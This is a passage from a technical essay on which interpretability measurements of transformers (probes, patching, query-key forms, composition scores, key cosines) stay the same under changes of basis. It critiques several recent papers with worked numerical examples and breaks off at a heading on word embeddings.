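The neuron adds a multiple of its output weights w to the stream, so w is a vector in V. Pairing w with u_i − u_j gives the direct effect of one unit of the neuron's activity on a logit difference, again with the final norm's divisor held fixed. This omits any effects through later layers. Pairing w with the input weights of a later neuron gives the direct connection between the two neurons. Pairing w with the neuron's own input weights r gives r^T w, whose sign shows whether the neuron adds to the quantity it detects or subtracts from it.

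Suppose we double a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights. In every basis, this doubles the neuron's input and halves its effect per unit of activity. The neuron's contribution on a given prompt, which is its activity times (u_i − u_j)^T w, stays the same.

A probe's score is β^T h plus a constant. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, therefore describe the probe as an element of the dual space and object to the common practice of adding β to an activation. Computing the score needs no inner product, but finding β may. Plain logistic regression chooses β by how well the scores predict the labels, so refitting the probe after a change of basis gives A^-T β and the same scores. If the fit also penalises the squared length of β, refitting generally changes the scores, because the penalty depends on the coordinates. Some researchers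 skip the fit and use the difference between the average activations of two classes as a probe. That difference is a vector in V, so taking its dot product with an activation means choosing an inner product.

Gradients are dual vectors too. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's and records the change in an output metric m, such as a logit difference. Attribution patching estimates the effects of many such replacements without running each one. It takes the gradient g of m with respect to the original activation h_1 and computes g^T(h_2 − h_1), where h_2 is the replacement. By definition, g maps a small change δ in the activation to the first-order change in m, g^T δ. Under a change of basis h' = Ah, the chain rule gives g' = A^-T g, so the estimate is the same in every basis. It can still be wrong because the network is nonlinear.

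This holds at every reading point, including ones where cosines are arbitrary. When a head's keys change by Λ^-T, the gradients with respect to those keys change by Λ. Adding the same vector to all the keys doesn't change the difference between any two of them. The length of a gradient and its cosine with h_2 − h_1 do require an inner product.

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, replaces a model's MLP layers with a large set of learned features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has a read vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the stream, and write vectors, which it adds to the outputs of later MLP layers. A read vector r is a dual vector, despite its name. The direct weight from one feature to another is r^T w, where w is the earlier feature's write vector. If the influence passes through an attention head, the weight is r^T W_OV w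 times the attention weight, with the attention pattern held fixed. Both weights stay the same under a change of basis. In the second, r^T W_OV w becomes (r^T A^-1)(A W_OV A^-1)(Aw), where each A^-1 cancels an A.

The features themselves depend on an inner product. Training minimizes a loss that includes the squared Euclidean length of the reconstruction error, so training in different coordinates could produce different features. Taking the cosine of two write vectors also requires an inner product, because both vectors are in V.

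### Pairing embeddings with unembeddings

The product W_U W_E of the unembedding and embedding matrices pairs every unembedding row with every token embedding. Ignoring the final norm, its entry u_i^T e_x is the logit that token i would receive if the residual stream held only the embedding of token x. A change of basis A leaves the product unchanged, because W_U A^-1 A W_E = W_U W_E. Adding the same vector c to every unembedding row, which doesn't affect the softmax output, adds c^T e_x to every entry in the column for x. Neither change therefore affects comparisons within a column, which show the tokens that the embedding of x directly favours.

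Inserting a head's output-value map W_OV between W_U and W_E gives W_U W_OV W_E. The column for token x contains the head's direct contribution to each logit when the head attends only to a position holding the embedding of x.

The tables W_E^T W_E and W_U W_U^T both require an inner product. The first compares vectors in V with each other and needs an inner product on V, while the second compares linear functions on V and needs one on V*. The causal inner product is one proposal for comparing the unembedding rows.

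In a model with tied embeddings, the embedding and unembedding tables contain the same numbers. The dot product of the "France" and "Paris" rows is then the logit of "Paris" when the residual stream holds the embedding of "France", so interpreting it requires no inner product. The cosine between the rows can't be interpreted this way, because it also divides by their lengths.

Even tied rows can sometimes shift together. If we add c to every row of GPT-2's shared array and subtract c from every position embedding, the stream starts with the same vectors, and all the logits at a given position change by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. With a long enough c, the cosine between any two token embeddings comes close to 1 while every prediction stays the same. A tied model with RoPE generally can't be shifted this way because it has no position embeddings from which to subtract c.

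### Two models with the same outputs

If two separately trained models have identical output distributions, their final activations are the same up to an invertible linear map, even if their architectures differ. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*.

Let the first model have final activation h(x) for context x and unembedding rows u_i, and let the second have h'(x) and u'_i. The final activation here is the vector that the unembedding multiplies, after the last norm and its gains. The theorem needs the following conditions, in the form that Nielsen and colleagues give:

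- Both models have final activations of the same dimension d, and both give the same next-token probabilities in every context.
- The first model's activations h(x) span V.
- The first model's unembedding differences u_i − u_0 span V*, where token 0 is any fixed token.

The last condition requires at least d + 1 tokens. Language models have far more than that, and GPT-2 has about 50,000. The condition on the activations is less obvious, because the final LayerNorm of GPT-2 small removes one direction, leaving the activations with only 767 dimensions before its bias is added. The bias moves them off that subspace, so they can span all 768.

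For the proof, choose d tokens whose differences u_i − u_0 are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a square matrix L. Let L' hold the same tokens' differences in the second model. Equal probabilities imply equal logit differences, so

L^T h(x) = L'^T h'(x) for every context x.

The left side spans d dimensions as x varies, because L is invertible and the activations span V. The right side must span them too, so L' is also invertible. This gives

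h'(x) = A h(x), where A = L'^-T L^T,

and A is invertible. For any token i, equal logit differences now imply

(u_i − u_0)^T h(x) = (u'_i − u'_0)^T A h(x).

Since the activations span V, we can remove h(x) from both sides and rearrange to get

u'_i − u'_0 = A^-T (u_i − u_0).

The converse also holds, because models related in this way have the same logit differences. At the last layer, the contragredient law therefore describes every pair of equivalent models that meets the conditions.

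The theorem determines only the differences between unembedding rows, so u'_i = A^-T u_i + c for some vector c. Roeder and colleagues claim in an appendix that a matrix alone relates the rows, but the softmax shift is a counterexample. Adding the same nonzero c to every row leaves the model's activations and probabilities unchanged. Any matrix relating the old rows to the new ones would have to leave all the differences between rows unchanged, so it would be the identity, which does not add c. The last step of their proof is wrong because it deletes a matrix column that multiplies the constant 1, which drops a constant vector.

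The result becomes stronger if both models end with RMSNorm. Let n(x) and n'(x) be the normalised vectors before the gains, so that h = Dn and h' = D'n' for diagonal matrices of nonzero gains. Then n' = Bn, where B = D'^-1 A D. RMSNorm gives n and n' the same length, √d, so B preserves the length of n(x) for every context. If the contexts are varied enough, only an orthogonal matrix can do this. For d = 768, that variety requires at least 768 × 769/2 = 295,296 contexts, the number of free entries in a symmetric matrix. The two models would then have the same cosines between their final stream vectors, even if neither was derived from the other.

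*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirements that the vectors span their spaces and that the models have the same dimension. Part of an activation may give zero with every unembedding difference, and part of an unembedding difference may give zero with every activation. Neither part affects the output. Once these parts are removed, an invertible linear map relates the remaining parts of the vectors in two equivalent models. The dimension of what remains, which the paper calls the model's effective complexity, equals the rank of the table of logit differences over all contexts and tokens. The paper selects the remaining parts with orthogonal projections, so the selected vectors depend on the dot product, but the dimension does not.

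They also ask which linear patterns equivalent models must share. In one such pattern, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Any invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel, so under the theorem's conditions either every equivalent model has this pattern at the last layer or none does. Linear equivalence alone doesn't guarantee that the angle between two non-parallel vectors is the same in every equivalent model.

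Identifiability in this sense relates one learned representation to another. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that this does not relate either representation to the true variables that generated the data.

### When the outputs are only close

Separately trained models almost never have identical output distributions. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, averaged over outputs drawn from the first model. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have a small KL divergence even when no linear map comes close to relating their activations.

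Their construction gives every unembedding row the same length ρ and places each activation nearest to the row of its most likely token. A second model swaps some of the rows and moves each cluster of activations along with its row. As ρ grows, both models give almost all the probability to the same token, so the KL divergence between them tends to zero. Increasing ρ doesn't move the activations in either model, and no linear map carries one model's activations to the other's. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' activations, which is 1 when a linear map relates them exactly, never rose above 0.001.

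This is possible because very unlikely tokens contribute little to the KL divergence but count fully in the proof of the exact theorem. Changing a token's probability from one in a million to one in a billion barely affects the divergence but lowers the token's logit by about 7 relative to the others.

The same paper reports a related effect in two image classifiers with two-dimensional activations, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one classifier and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is not small, so the experiment shows only that models with similar performance can have different geometry. This is a weaker finding than the theorem's.

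In the 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter measure of closeness, the root-mean-square distance between the two models' centred logits. If this distance is small and the logits vary in all d dimensions, the mean canonical correlation is high. KL divergence bounds this distance only if no token's probability ever falls below some τ > 0, in which case the squared distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least about 23 million, which is too large for the bound to be informative about language models.

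The choice of measure affects distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. In experiments on synthetic and image data, students trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of its linear structure than students trained on KL divergence. On one image dataset, linear probes recovered the teacher's concepts much better from the logit-matched student.

Ordinary training may still lead to similar activations. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layer's activations were more linearly related across models than those of three earlier layers. In smaller experiments, similarity rose with the amount of data and network size. In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues also found more similar activations in wider networks.

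A weakness of the GPT-2 comparison, though, is that it first reduced each model's activations to between 16 and 768 principal components, and choosing the leading components requires an inner product. Canonical correlation itself does not need one, because it compares the values of linear functions on the two sets of activations.

All these guarantees apply only to the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem, so two models with the same outputs may have quite different activations in those layers.

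### Reading weights through the vocabulary

Pairing a model's weights with its token vectors replaces arbitrary coordinates with labelled ones, because tokens mean the same thing in every model that shares a vocabulary. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) applied this to all of a transformer's weights, mainly using GPT-2 medium, and listed the highest-scoring tokens for each weight vector.

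Weights that write to the residual stream, such as a neuron's output weights w, can be read by computing W_U w. This pairs w with every row of the unembedding, so it needs no inner product. Reading an early layer's weights this way assumes that later layers leave what those weights write largely intact.

Weights that read from the stream are harder, because a neuron's input weights r and the unembedding rows are both dual vectors. Dar and colleagues began with an exact identity. If W_U^+ is a matrix that undoes the unembedding, so that W_U^+ W_U = I, then

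r^T h = (r^T W_U^+)(W_U h).

The second factor is the vector of logits for h, so r^T W_U^+ gives the weight that the neuron places on each token's logit. If W_U^+ is the pseudo-inverse (W_U^T W_U)^-1 W_U^T, a change of basis turns it into A W_U^+, and the token weights stay the same.

In practice, they replaced the inverse with a transpose and computed W_U r. In a model with untied embeddings, each score is then a product of two dual vectors, so the top tokens can depend on the basis. Suppose r = (1, 1) and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The scores are 1 and 0.5, so the first token ranks first. After the change of basis A = diag(3, 1), r becomes (1/3, 1) and the rows become (1/3, 0) and (0, 0.5). The scores are now 1/9 and 0.5, so the second token ranks first.

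The main reason for substituting the transpose for the pseudo-inverse was practical. People read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, so it matters how much of r survives when only its largest entries are kept. In a test on GPT-2 medium, 300 random vectors were projected, and the 1,000 largest entries of each were used to reproduce the original dot products. The transpose scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10. The pseudo-inverse did better when many more entries were kept, and in GPT-2 large its results were erratic but usually better than the transpose's. The transpose would be an exact inverse, up to scale, only if W_U^T W_U were a multiple of the identity, and whether it is depends on the coordinates.

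They gave a second reason, which needs no such approximation. Feeding a neuron each token's *input* embedding and measuring how strongly it responds shows what the neuron detects. This computes r^T e_x for every token x, which pairs a dual vector with a vector. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so W_U r and W_E^T r are the same list, and the approximate inverse turns out to be an exact pairing. In an untied model the two lists differ, and only the one from the input embeddings is independent of the basis. Even in GPT-2, the preceding norm's gains must first be absorbed into r, but Dar and colleagues left normalisation out of their weight analysis.

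The lists they obtained were often easy to interpret. One head's output-value map linked words related to gender, and another linked place names. However, they picked these heads by hand from 384, and drew their examples of neurons from the roughly 5% whose input and output lists overlapped by at least 15%. Better evidence is that a neuron's own input and output weights had more top tokens in common than randomly matched weights from different neurons.

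Their comparison of separately trained models shows most clearly why the vocabulary helps. They compared two versions of BERT, an earlier Google language model, that differed only in their random seeds. When they correlated the raw weights, the matching between layers looked random. After projecting the weights onto the vocabulary, they found that each layer tended to match the same layer in the other model.

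Dar and colleagues also tried to carry activations from one model to another by computing the logits in the first model and applying the pseudo-inverse of the second model's unembedding. This resembles the map A = L'^-T L^T from the identifiability proof, but it uses the unembedding rows instead of their differences, so a softmax shift in either model can change the result. If we first subtract the average row from each unembedding, the proof guarantees that the map works for final activations when the two models have the same outputs and meet the theorem's conditions. Dar and colleagues instead fed activations from various layers of GPT-2 medium into the last three layers of a smaller GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The combined model reached about 70% accuracy with 3 of 11 random seeds and did no better than chance (50%) with the other 8.

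## What can be said about a query-key matrix without an inner product?

The query-key form W_QK maps two stream vectors to an attention score without an inner product. Researchers also want to describe the form itself, for instance by its eigenvalues or by how closely it matches other heads' matrices, and many of these descriptions need an inner product.

### Forms and maps have different invariants

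A change of basis A turns W_QK into A^-T W_QK A^-1 and W_OV into A W_OV A^-1. A property of either matrix needs no inner product if it stays the same for every invertible A.

The rank of both matrices passes this test. W_QK also splits into a symmetric part, S = (W_QK + W_QK^T)/2, and an antisymmetric part, T = (W_QK − W_QK^T)/2. A change of basis turns W_QK into A^-T W_QK A^-1, whose transpose is A^-T W_QK^T A^-1, so the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the new matrix are the transformed S and T. The signature of S is the number of its positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. By Sylvester's law of inertia, a change of basis can alter the sizes of these eigenvalues but not the three counts.

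Eigenvalues are defined only for linear maps from a space to itself. W_OV is such a map, so an eigenvector x satisfies W_OV x = λx, where both sides are vectors in V. If λ is negative, the head writes the reverse of what it reads along x, and this is true in every basis. W_QK y is a dual vector, the function that scores any x against y, so the equation W_QK y = λy would equate a dual vector with a vector. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches lengths, so they need an inner product for both matrices.

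The earlier two-dimensional example applied the change of basis diag(3, 1) to the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The law for W_QK changes the rows to (1/9, 2/3) and (0, 1), and the eigenvalues from 1 and 1 to 1/9 and 1. The law for W_OV changes the rows to (1, 6) and (0, 1), which leaves both eigenvalues at 1 but raises the largest singular value from about 2.4 to about 6.2.

| Property | Same in every basis for W_QK? | Same in every basis for W_OV? |
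|---|---|---|
| Rank | Yes | Yes |
| Split into symmetric and antisymmetric parts | Yes | No |
| Signature of the symmetric part | Yes | No |
| Eigenvalues and trace | No | Yes |
| Singular values and Frobenius norm | No | No |

RMSNorm restricts the changes of basis to rotations, reflections and one overall scale, provided its gains are first absorbed into the weights. LayerNorm does the same if the all-ones direction is also removed. A rotation or reflection is its own inverse transpose, so the two laws agree up to a scale factor, and every "No" in the table becomes a "Yes" up to that factor.

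### One form on its own

Without an inner product, the query-key form of a typical head contains almost no information. In a head of width d_h, the rows of W_Q and W_K are 2d_h dual vectors. If 2d_h is at most d, these vectors are linearly independent for all but exceptional weights. GPT-2 small, for example, has 128 of them per head in a 768-dimensional space.

A change of basis can send any such set to any other. We can add rows to the first stack to get an invertible d × d matrix B, and to the second to get B'. If we choose A^-1 = B^-1 B', then BA^-1 = B', so each row of the first stack goes to the matching row of the second.

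In particular, some basis turns the rows of W_Q into the functions that return coordinates 1 to d_h, and the rows of W_K into those that return coordinates d_h + 1 to 2d_h. The score of x against y is then

x_1 y_{d_h+1} + x_2 y_{d_h+2} + … + x_{d_h} y_{2d_h}.

Every head of this width has the same formula in a suitable basis, whether it copies names, attends to the previous token or still has its random initial weights. This is also true with RoPE, because the forms W_Q^T R(τ) W_K at different offsets τ all depend on the rows of W_Q and W_K, so one change of basis puts them all into a standard form.

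The signature follows from the formula. A vector's score against itself is a sum of terms x_i x_{d_h+i}, and each of these equals

¼(x_i + x_{d_h+i})² − ¼(x_i − x_{d_h+i})².

The symmetric part therefore has d_h positive eigenvalues, d_h negative ones and d − 2d_h zeros. For GPT-2 small, the counts are 64, 64 and 640.

O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, proves this result differently and confirms it in all 9,512 heads of fourteen language models. He also uses it to correct an earlier analysis of one GPT-2 head. That analysis reported that 33 of 64 eigenvalues of the symmetric part were negative and suggested that they made the head suppress itself, but it counted only the 64 largest eigenvalues. The symmetric part has 128 nonzero eigenvalues, 64 positive and 64 negative, as in any other head of that width, so the number of negative eigenvalues can't explain what is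 special about this head.

If a head were as wide as the stream and W_QK were invertible, W_QK^-1 W_QK^T would be a map from V to V, and its eigenvalues would be further invariants of the form. A single narrow head has no such invariants, and neither does a small group of them. Six GPT-2 small heads have 6 × 128 = 768 query and key rows, and if these are independent, a change of basis can turn them into any other independent set of 768 rows. The rows of a seventh head are then combinations of these 768, with coefficients that do not depend on the basis of the stream. The basis-independent information is therefore in how a head's weights relate to other heads, to the token embeddings and to the model's activations on real text.

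### What O'Desky's other measurements assume

O'Desky also measures how large the eigenvalues are, which requires an inner product. His main summary is a "profile" of four numbers that add up to 1. One is the antisymmetric part's share of the form's squared Frobenius norm (the sum of its squared entries). The other three describe how closely the positive eigenvalues of the symmetric part match the negative ones in size, and which set is larger. He states that the profile does not change under positive scaling or orthogonal changes of coordinates.

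By this measure, the positive eigenvalues dominate in 57.4% of the heads and the negative ones in 14.1%, and the two nearly balance in the remaining 28.5%. The symmetric part of a random matrix has about half of the squared norm, and its share is larger than that in 76% to 99% of heads, depending on the model.

General changes of basis can move a head from one group to another. For example, a head of width 1 in a two-dimensional stream could have W_Q = (1, 0) and W_K = (0, 1). The symmetric part of its query-key matrix then has eigenvalues ½ and −½, which balance exactly. One change of basis leaves W_Q as it is and turns W_K into (1, 0.1), which gives eigenvalues of about 1.0025 and −0.0025. Another keeps the same W_Q but turns W_K into (−1, 0.1), which gives about −1.0025 and 0.0025. Each version has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, but the head goes from balanced to almost entirely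 positive or almost entirely negative.

The same limit applies to his finding that the sizes of the eigenvalues roughly follow a gamma distribution, and to his estimate of effective rank, the participation ratio, which is computed from the singular values. The ratio equals 1 for a form of rank one and d_h when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Its median over the heads is 48.5.

Normalisation makes these measurements meaningful because it rules out the changes of basis in the example. But O'Desky leaves normalisation out of his analysis and defines each form from the query and key weights alone. Moving a factor between the norm's gains and those weights changes the form without changing what the model computes. This can change the form's profile, but not its signature. Absorbing the gains into the weights before computing the profile would prevent this.

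### Using tokens as a reference

Evaluating the form on every pair of token embeddings gives the table W_E^T W_QK W_E, which contains the attention score for each pair of tokens, ignoring normalisation and position. No change of basis affects this table. Elhage and colleagues examined tables like this in small models without MLP layers and warned that entries for different query tokens are not comparable. The softmax acts on the scores of one query at a time, so only differences between those scores affect the attention weights.

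*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* tests whether a head copies tokens using the table M = W_U W_OV W_E, whose column for token x holds the head's direct effect on each logit when it attends to x. An eigenvector of M with a positive eigenvalue represents a combination of tokens that raises the logits of that same combination. Copying requires positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 had mostly positive eigenvalues, and reading the tables directly also suggested that these heads copy.

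This test can compare a table's inputs with its outputs without an inner product because the same vocabulary labels both. M has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the smaller d_h × d_h matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O. A change of basis inside the head turns this smaller matrix into a similar one, which has the same eigenvalues.

However, the eigenvalues are not gauge invariant, because the softmax shift of the unembedding adds the same amount to every entry in a column of M. Suppose M is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that each token raises only its own logit. A shift that subtracts 2 from every entry gives rows (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), with eigenvalues 1 and −3. Each token still raises its own logit by 1 relative to the other's, so the head copies as before. Subtracting the average row of the unembedding first fixes this, giving eigenvalues of 1 and 0 in both cases.

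Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying "on average", but not as proof. They point out that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits, because its eigenvectors need not be orthogonal. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −4) and (2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, but attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

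They applied the same test to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The head must match the current token against keys that contain information about the token before each key's position, which an earlier head supplies. Multiplying the token embeddings, the earlier head's W_OV and the induction head's W_QK gives a table of scores between tokens, and positive eigenvalues suggest that tokens match themselves. The eigenvalues of W_QK alone depend on the basis of the residual stream, but those of this table do not, because its rows and columns correspond to tokens.

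### Comparing heads with each other

The earlier head's output affects the later head's keys through the product W_QK W_OV, with W_QK from the later head and W_OV from the earlier one. The product is itself a bilinear form and needs no inner product. Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number for the strength of such a connection, so they divided the Frobenius norm of the product by the norms of the two matrices:

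‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖).

Similar scores use W_QK^T for connections through the queries and the later head's W_OV for connections through the values. In a two-layer model, the only substantial connections were through the second layer's keys, and they all came from one first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. This helped uncover how induction heads work. The original diagram of the scores contained an error caused by a software bug, which the paper now flags and corrects.

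These composition scores use only W_QK and W_OV, so they do not depend on the coordinates inside either head, but they do depend on the residual stream's inner product. If both matrices have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), their score is about 0.71. After the change of basis diag(3, 1), with each matrix transformed by its own rule, the score is about 0.22. A score of exactly zero stays zero in every basis, because it means the later head reads nothing the earlier one writes.

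In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object to this dependence. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors changes the score but not the product. They also object that the score gives most weight to the directions with the largest singular values. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the strength of the weights and compares only subspaces.

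The projection kernel measures how much the subspace an earlier head writes to, spanned by the columns of W_O, overlaps with the subspace a later head's keys read from, spanned by the rows of W_K. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each subsequent angle is the smallest among directions orthogonal to those already chosen. For heads of width 64, the kernel ranges from 0, when the subspaces are orthogonal, to 64, when they coincide. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream, it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3.

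The projection kernel does not depend on the coordinates inside the heads. Replacing W_K by Λ^-T W_K mixes its rows but leaves their span the same, and Yao and colleagues cite the projection kernel as an analysis that handles this correctly. However, the angles between the subspaces still depend on the residual stream's inner product. Suppose an earlier head writes along w = (1, 1) and a later head reads with r = (1, 1). The projection kernel is 1, the maximum for one-dimensional subspaces. The change of basis diag(3, 1) turns w into (3, 1) and r into (1/3, 1). Their pairing is still 2, but the projection kernel falls to 0.36. The objection about inserting a matrix and its inverse therefore applies to the projection kernel as well.

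In a normalised stream, the composition score and the projection kernel are both invariant once the gains have been absorbed, so invariance is no reason to prefer either. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed both for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. The rank correlations between the two measures were 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs, but −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% of either measure. The pairs with the strongest projection kernel scores were mostly between heads that earlier work had assigned roles in the circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence. The strongest composition scores involved 16 heads with known roles and 30 without. This suggests that the projection kernel, which measures overlap between subspaces, is a better guide to which heads work together, although it treats a direction that a head barely reads the same as one it reads strongly.

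### Cosines between keys

Unless a head normalises its own queries and keys, its key space has no fixed inner product that all gauge transformations preserve, even if the model normalises the residual stream. *KeyDiff* (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that relies on an inner product in this space. While generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the length of the text. KeyDiff limits the cache to a fixed size by discarding the keys most similar to the others. It computes the cosine between every pair of keys in a head and keeps the keys with the lowest total similarity to the others. A faster version compares each key only with the average key.

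On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, KeyDiff with a limit of 8,192 tokens removed about 23% of the cache on average and lowered the accuracy of two Llama models by no more than 0.04%. A limit of 6,144 tokens removed about 33% and lowered accuracy by up to 1.5%. KeyDiff did better than other methods on most of the tasks, and it doesn't need to store attention weights. Park, Jones and colleagues attribute its performance to a pattern they observed: keys with low cosine similarity to the other keys tend to receive high attention, whatever the query.

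But the same model can be written with different weights, and this can change which tokens KeyDiff keeps. For example, KeyDiff might have room for only one of the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). Their total cosines with the other two are about 0.45, 0.89 and 1.34, so KeyDiff keeps the first, which has the lowest total. Tripling the first coordinate of every key and dividing the first coordinate of every query by 3 changes no attention score, but the totals become about 0.83, 0.55 and 1.39, so KeyDiff keeps the second. This can also happen in the Llama models, which use RoPE, if the two coordinates belong to different rotary planes.

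The paper's theoretical argument has the same weakness. Let k* be a key that receives high attention from a query q, and let k̄ be the average of the other keys. If cos(k*, q) = β is positive and cos(k̄, q) = α is negative, then

cos(k̄, k*) ≤ 1 − ½(β − α)².

When β is near 1 and α is near −1, the important key must point away from the average, and KeyDiff will keep it. The inequality holds in any coordinates, but the strength of the bound depends on which coordinates are used. Let q = (1, 0), k* = (1, 1) and k̄ = (−1, 1). The bound and the cosine between the keys are both 0. Multiplying the second coordinate of every key by 10 leaves the scores at 1 and −1, since the query has a zero there, but raises both the bound and the cosine to 0.98. The important key now points in almost the same direction as the average, although the head's attention has not changed.

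Yao and colleagues dispute the claim that the geometry of the keys explains KeyDiff's performance, but not the performance itself. Good results on several trained models suggest that cosines are useful in the coordinates those models happen to have. Training may favour certain coordinates, for instance because weight decay tends to balance the sizes of W_Q and W_K.

### A distance defined by the queries

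An invariant comparison of two keys can start from what the head does with them. It uses a key k only through the scores q^T k, so replacing k_1 by k_2 changes the score for a query q by q^T(k_1 − k_2), leaving aside the division by √d_h. Squaring this change and averaging over the queries that the model produces gives

d² = E[(q^T(k_1 − k_2))²] = (k_1 − k_2)^T E[qq^T] (k_1 − k_2).

Yao and colleagues derive this distance as a replacement for the cosine in KeyDiff. Let Ω = E[qq^T]. When q becomes Λq, Ω becomes ΛΩΛ^T and the difference between the keys becomes Λ^-T(k_1 − k_2). The Λ factors cancel in d², so it stays the same. Adding the same vector to every key also leaves d² unchanged.

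Suppose the queries (2, 1) and (0, 1) are equally common, and the keys are (1, 1) and (2, 0). The difference between the keys is (−1, 1), so their squared Euclidean distance is 2. Replacing (2, 0) with (1, 1) lowers the first query's score by 1 and raises the second's by 1, so the mean squared change, d², is 1. The matrix Ω has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the matrix formula also gives d² = 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

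If we rescale the keys by diag(3, 1), we have to divide the first coordinate of every query by 3 to keep the scores the same. The keys become (3, 1) and (6, 0), and the queries become (2/3, 1) and (0, 1). The squared Euclidean distance between the keys rises to 10, but replacing one key with the other still changes each score by 1, so d² is still 1.

If the queries span the whole query space, Ω is an inner product on the keys. This is consistent with the result that no *fixed* inner product is invariant under every gauge transformation, because Ω changes with the keys. If Ω is a multiple of the identity, d is proportional to Euclidean distance. For keys of equal length, d then ranks pairs in the same order as cosine similarity.

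The distance depends on which queries are included in the average, so two keys may be interchangeable on English prose but quite different on computer code. It also requires an estimate of future queries, which KeyDiff does not need. The distance does not include the values, which a complete rule for discarding tokens would have to take into account. If two tokens have identical keys but different values, d is zero, yet discarding one can change the head's output.

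### Features shared by queries and keys

Averages over queries and keys can also show why a head attends to a particular token. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, choose a feature, such as the category of an item in a list, and pair each query with two kinds of key. In one case the key matches the query on this feature (k⁺), and in the other it does not (k⁻), with everything else kept the same as far as possible. They then compute

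ΔC = E[q k⁺^T] − E[q k⁻^T].

ΔC is built from queries and keys, but it is a linear map, not a bilinear form. When q becomes Λq and k becomes Λ^-T k, q k^T becomes Λ q k^T Λ^-1. ΔC changes in the same way, so its rank, eigenvalues and trace stay the same. The trace is the average score of matching keys minus the average score of non-matching keys, which is how much the feature contributes to attention on average.

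The later steps use singular values, which depend on the coordinates. Lee and colleagues estimate the feature's number of dimensions by counting how many singular values they need to reach 99% of the squared Frobenius norm. If ΔC has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), the count is 2. After the same rescaling of the keys by diag(3, 1), the rows are (1, 0) and (3, 1), and the count is 1. The leading singular vectors, which they take as the feature's directions in the query and key spaces, also depend on the coordinates. If ΔC has an exact low rank, a change of basis doesn't affect which subspaces are identified, because its column space and row space transform with the queries and keys. With real data, ΔC has some noise in every direction, so the analyst must choose a cutoff.

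They then split each query into a part inside the feature's subspace and a part orthogonal to it, which also splits the attention score in two. The two parts of the score always add up to the whole, but their sizes depend on which directions count as orthogonal. Suppose the feature's direction in query space is (1, 1), and both the query and the key are (1, 0). The score is 1, and the feature accounts for 1/2 of it. After the rescaling, the feature's direction is (1/3, 1), the query is (1/3, 0) and the key is (3, 0). The score is still 1, but the feature now accounts for 1/10 of it.

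Using the eigenvectors of ΔC instead of its singular vectors would remove this dependence. The right eigenvectors transform like queries and the left ones like keys, so together they split a query the same way in every basis. But eigenvectors can be nearly parallel, which makes the split sensitive to noise.

The experiments give evidence that the subspaces matter in the models tested. In a small trained head whose features were known in advance, the method found the right number of dimensions whenever the head was wide enough to store the features separately. In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, five categories, including fruits and animals, each gave a ΔC of estimated rank 1. Swapping two keys' components in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved much more attention from one item to the other than swapping them in a random subspace, though it did not move all of it.

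Lee and colleagues also studied how the model keeps track of which object is in which box. They found a subspace of two or three dimensions for the order in which the objects appeared, and another of nine or ten dimensions for the object's identity. Swapping the keys' components in both subspaces moved most of the attention to the other box. This shows that the edits work on the model as stored, but the estimated dimensions and the share of a score that each subspace explains could differ in an equivalent copy of the model with rescaled queries and keys.

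## How far can cosine similarity move while the model stays the same?

Where a network allows every invertible change of basis, as plain attention does for keys and values, a change of basis can give two activations that aren't parallel any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. Word embeddings and recommender systems have the same freedom. They are simpler than transformers, so it is easier to see which part of the training objective leaves the cosines undetermined.

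### Word embeddings

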